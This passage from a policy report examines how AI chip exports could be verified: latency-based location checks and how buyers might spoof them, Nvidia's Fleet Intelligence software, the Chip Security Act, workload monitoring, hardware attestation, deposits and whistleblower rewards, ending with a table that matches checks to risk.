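Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre. Even over a radio link, which can carry signals at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, the chip could be no more than 900 kilometres away, so it cannot be in Shenzhen.

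The buyer can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a quick reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply is ambiguous, since one that takes 30 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen or from a badly connected building in Kuala Lumpur. Landmarks in several cities would narrow the possibilities. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives the method's precision as roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China but might not separate Hanoi from a Chinese city across the border.

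GPS is accurate to a few metres, but IAPS notes that someone can fake its signals with about $200 of equipment. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* adds that GPS signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre.

A determined buyer could attack the delay method too. Some versions estimate distance from typical internet speeds, so a buyer with an uncongested private fibre line could make a chip look closer than it is. A verifier that uses the physical limit on signal speed avoids this error but can only place the chip within a larger area. Stealing the chips' keys would be more damaging, because an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur could then answer for a chip in Shenzhen. If each chip had its own key, the buyer would need to steal 400 keys to cover the fifty servers.

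IAPS thinks combining the method with a central register of chips would make large-scale faking impractical for most groups other than states. States might still manage it, and some front companies may be working for one.

IAPS estimates that a software version of the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, about the price of three of the fifty servers. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, found the system to be the cheapest of the options in Congress's main chip-tracking bill.

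Avellar warns that the method gives little information during shipping and storage, because chips cannot respond while they are in boxes. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case were allegedly in a rented warehouse. A seller would need to set a deadline for every chip to respond and investigate those that don't.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its own monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. The data centre installs a small program on each server, and the program sends readings on the chips' health and use to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia describes the program as read-only, has published its source code and offers the service for free.

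The software can also check that a chip is genuine. The chip signs a record of its firmware (built-in control software), and an Nvidia service compares the record with the expected values. The checks run daily or on demand, but Nvidia offers them only for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The software can monitor the older Hopper chips, including the H100s and H200s in the Hao Global case, but can't verify them this way. This limit may not come from the hardware, since Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of delay-based location on H100s.

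An Nvidia official said in 2025 that the company's location software would estimate where a chip is from the communication delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Its use was optional at first. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* later reported that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, but that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user.

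Nvidia expanded its checks on 30 November 2026. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the company will require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI to use the software, so that Commerce Department auditors can verify which chips the providers have and where. Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose.

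Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips. By comparison, the servers one buyer ordered in the Super Micro case would have held about 67,000. Customers install the software themselves, so a dishonest customer could leave it off the servers it plans to sell. Nvidia would notice only if it compared the enrolled chips with a list of those delivered, which requires serial numbers from the server makers and distributors between it and the customer.

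### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of checking. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

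Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed for this on 3 December 2026. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not published the final text of the defence bill, and Congress had not passed it. People familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the chip measures had changed little.

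A version from 28 June, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, gives the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The department could accept:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for;
- location checks using a landmark server;
- another method that demonstrates "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chips.

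The attestation option is itself a declaration. It is open only to companies headquartered in the US, their subsidiaries and others that the department considers reliable, and it requires continuous, secure control of the chips. A large American cloud company could probably use it for its own data centre in Malaysia, while the Malaysian company would need an audit or a location check.

The June text also lets the department keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and lets it require companies to report chips whose location they cannot confirm. The department can waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and certain other conditions are met.

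In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random and that the deadlines are too long. The first objection is sound, because an operator that knows the date of an audit can prepare the site. The Commerce Department could fix this in its regulations without a change to the Act.

### The industry's objections

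In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account. Nvidia's decision to require location software from some customers weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, though it doesn't show that the software would withstand an attack.

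Nvidia also objected that a tracking system could become a backdoor, kill switch or spyware. Other critics compared the idea with the Clipper Chip, a US encryption chip of the 1990s that would have let the authorities decrypt communications. China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia about similar risks.

The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the text explicitly forbids such features, but the June version provides only that nothing in the Act directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, a geofence or new hardware for location checks. It leaves the department's other powers unchanged. A better reply is that a location check needs only a signed answer and a clock, so it gives nobody access to the customer's data or control of the chip.

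The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that buyers can fake a location reported by software, but argues that a smuggler supplying a large data centre would have to do so for thousands of chips. That is a good answer for large orders, but faking the locations of eight chips would be easier.

Supporters of tougher rules complain that a system that only locates chips is too weak, because it cannot stop them from working in China. Foster plans to propose requiring advanced chips to verify a licence before they can connect. Because a chip would stop without a licence, this looks much more like the kill switch Nvidia fears than a location check does.

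### What a computing provider can observe

Location checks do not help when a Chinese company rents chips that stay in Malaysia. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls such remote access "a path of least resistance" around the chip controls. A provider can partly test a customer's declared use by monitoring the machines instead of reading the customer's data.

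Besides its billing records, the provider can use software such as Fleet Intelligence to measure power consumption, temperature, memory traffic and the share of time each chip is busy. Traffic between servers also helps identify a training run, because chips training a large model exchange results after each step, while answering users' questions usually needs less traffic.

The provider can also estimate the size of a training run. An H100 performs at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a customer runs 1,000 of them for 30 days at 40 per cent of that speed, the total is

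1,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 10²⁴ operations

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This customer would take about ten months to perform that many. If it had declared a small research project, it would need to explain its usage well before then.

These measurements cost little because providers collect most of them for billing and maintenance. They are estimates, though, and a customer could disguise a training run by mixing it with other work or dividing it among providers. They also cannot show whether the customer is training the model for someone else.

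The technology trade group ITI objected to a version of the Chip Security Act that raised the possibility of "workload verification methods". In Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, ITI argues that even hinting at reports to the US government on customers' work would worsen foreign concerns about American technology. Those concerns could lead a customer to choose a Chinese supplier instead. The bill's June text does not mention workload verification by name. A provider could limit the intrusion by keeping the workload readings itself and giving an auditor only those that contradict a declaration.

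### What hardware attestation could add

Hardware attestation could give providers proof of some things they now have to guess. A chip can sign a statement that it is running a particular program, and a provider could compare that statement with the customer's declaration. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a more ambitious scheme, with verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have inspected. That centre could, for example, rerun a sample of the work and report only whether it matched the declaration. Governments would have to build most of this infrastructure before the scheme could be used.

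Attestation could also help developers that supply model weights. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE released Weight Custody Manifest, a draft standard for keeping weights encrypted until the customer's machine proves that it meets the developer's conditions. A separate service checks the proof and releases the decryption key to that machine. The developer can withdraw access later, which an ordinary download does not allow.

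OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an H100. But the public demonstration uses synthetic evidence and skips the cryptographic check of the AI chip (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). The system also cannot distinguish a legitimate signature from one that an attacker makes with a key taken from the hardware. An attacker who obtained the decrypted weights once would have a permanent copy.

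### Deposits and bonds

A deposit or surety bond makes a false claim expensive even for a buyer with no other assets, but it doesn't test any of the buyer's claims. The buyer could pay a deposit into an account that neither side controls and lose it after an agreed event, such as a failed inspection. For a bond, the buyer would pay a fee to an insurer or bank that guarantees the payment.

The required deposit depends heavily on the other checks. Deterring the front company takes a deposit of more than $15 million if the chance of detection is 20 per cent, but $3.4 million would be enough if location checks and inspections raised that chance to 90 per cent. For an honest buyer that borrows at 8 per cent and must leave the money in place for three years, the smaller deposit would cut the cost from $3.6 million to about $0.8 million.

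US importers already post bonds to guarantee that they will pay customs duties, so the legal form is familiar. Unpaid duty is easy to establish, but a breach of an end-use promise may be disputed for years. Few honest companies would agree to post a bond if a broken network cable could cost them $3.4 million, so the contract would need to allow time for repairs and provide for an independent person to decide disputes.

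### Rewards for insiders

Employees may know about a false owner, a hidden customer or a planned resale that no outside check would find. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay them for telling BIS. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that a whistleblower could receive between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines collected. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, and employers could not dismiss or harass anyone who lawfully made one.

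The Senate passed the bill in May 2026 and sent it to the House. It is not among the three chip measures that Eastland lists as part of the defence package.

The programme would cost taxpayers relatively little because the rewards would come from fines, but this also makes the incentive uneven. If BIS collected $30 million from an established company, the informant would receive $3 million to $9 million. Someone who reported the shell company in Kuala Lumpur, which has $40,000, would receive at most $12,000 for informing on people who may be dangerous. The bill is therefore more likely to attract reports from employees of American manufacturers and large distributors. Those reports could still be valuable in cases of insider help, where the seller's other checks are weakest.

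### Buyers the checks misjudge

A real company can pass many of these checks while acting for somebody else. Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's chips did not settle whether Megaspeed was doing this, which Megaspeed denies. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, quotes Jensen Huang telling senators that he "did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China". But a count on one day cannot show where the chips will be the next month or who is using them remotely.

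Checks also exclude eligible buyers. A new company has no trading history, and a family firm in a country without an online register may be unable to prove who owns it. A freelance security researcher has no employer to confirm their profession. A data centre with a poor network connection may fail a location check because it responds slowly. Large companies have lawyers to deal with such problems, so strict document requirements tend to favour them.

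Sellers can reduce this harm by accepting different kinds of evidence for the same claim. The family firm could supply audited accounts, and the poorly connected data centre could choose an inspection. A researcher without an institution might start with limited access and earn more over time.

### Matching the checks to the risk

A declaration is most worth checking when the harm could be serious and the seller cannot revoke access. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* similarly argues for replacing blanket restrictions with conditions based on how easily people can smuggle or misuse a product. The design below applies this reasoning to sales that the rules would allow to an eligible buyer.

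| Access | Harm from a false declaration | Checks to add | Is a declaration alone defensible? | Who disputes this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model with standard safeguards | Low | Searches for linked accounts | Yes, at sign-up | Anthropic, which has tightened checks on some groups after finding fraudulent accounts |
| Hosted model with fewer safeguards for cyber or biology work | High | Identity, profession or employer, monitoring of use | No | Users who object to handing over identity documents |
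| A few rented chips | Low | Usage limits, searches for linked accounts | Yes | The Commerce Department in 2024, when it proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers |
| Hundreds of rented chips for weeks | High | Identity, ownership, the final client, workload monitoring, a deposit from new customers | No | Cloud companies, which fear losing foreign customers |
| One or two AI servers | Moderate | Identity, ownership, occasional random inspection | Only for intended use, and only from an established buyer | BIS, which requires licences for five countries whatever the size of the order |
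| A large order of AI servers | High | The same, plus source of funds, location checks and a deposit from unknown buyers | No | The Semiconductor Industry Association, over location checks |
| Weights of a model with little dangerous ability | Low | None | Yes | Critics who cite ChatBIT, the Chinese military tool built on Llama |
| Weights that could do serious harm | Severe | Release only to a small vetted group, on approved hardware | No | Customers who want full control of the models they run |

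Among the cases where a declaration alone is enough, renting a few chips is the most doubtful. Unlike a declaration, the identity checks in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have caught a customer who opened fifty small accounts under invented names. A provider might catch the same customer by comparing payment methods and patterns of use, without asking every small customer for identity documents, but it cannot see accounts at rival companies. If such splitting became common, identity checks would be justified for small rentals too.

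The dividing lines would also have to move as the technology improves. For rented chips, the seller could set the limit in units of computing power, as BIS does. For models, the developer would have to test what each new version can do before deciding which row it belongs in.

The June text of the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department vary the Act's requirements by region and company, and would have it consider easing export restrictions for chips that have a security mechanism. An honest data centre operator in Malaysia would then have a commercial reason to accept location checks, because they could help it get a licence.
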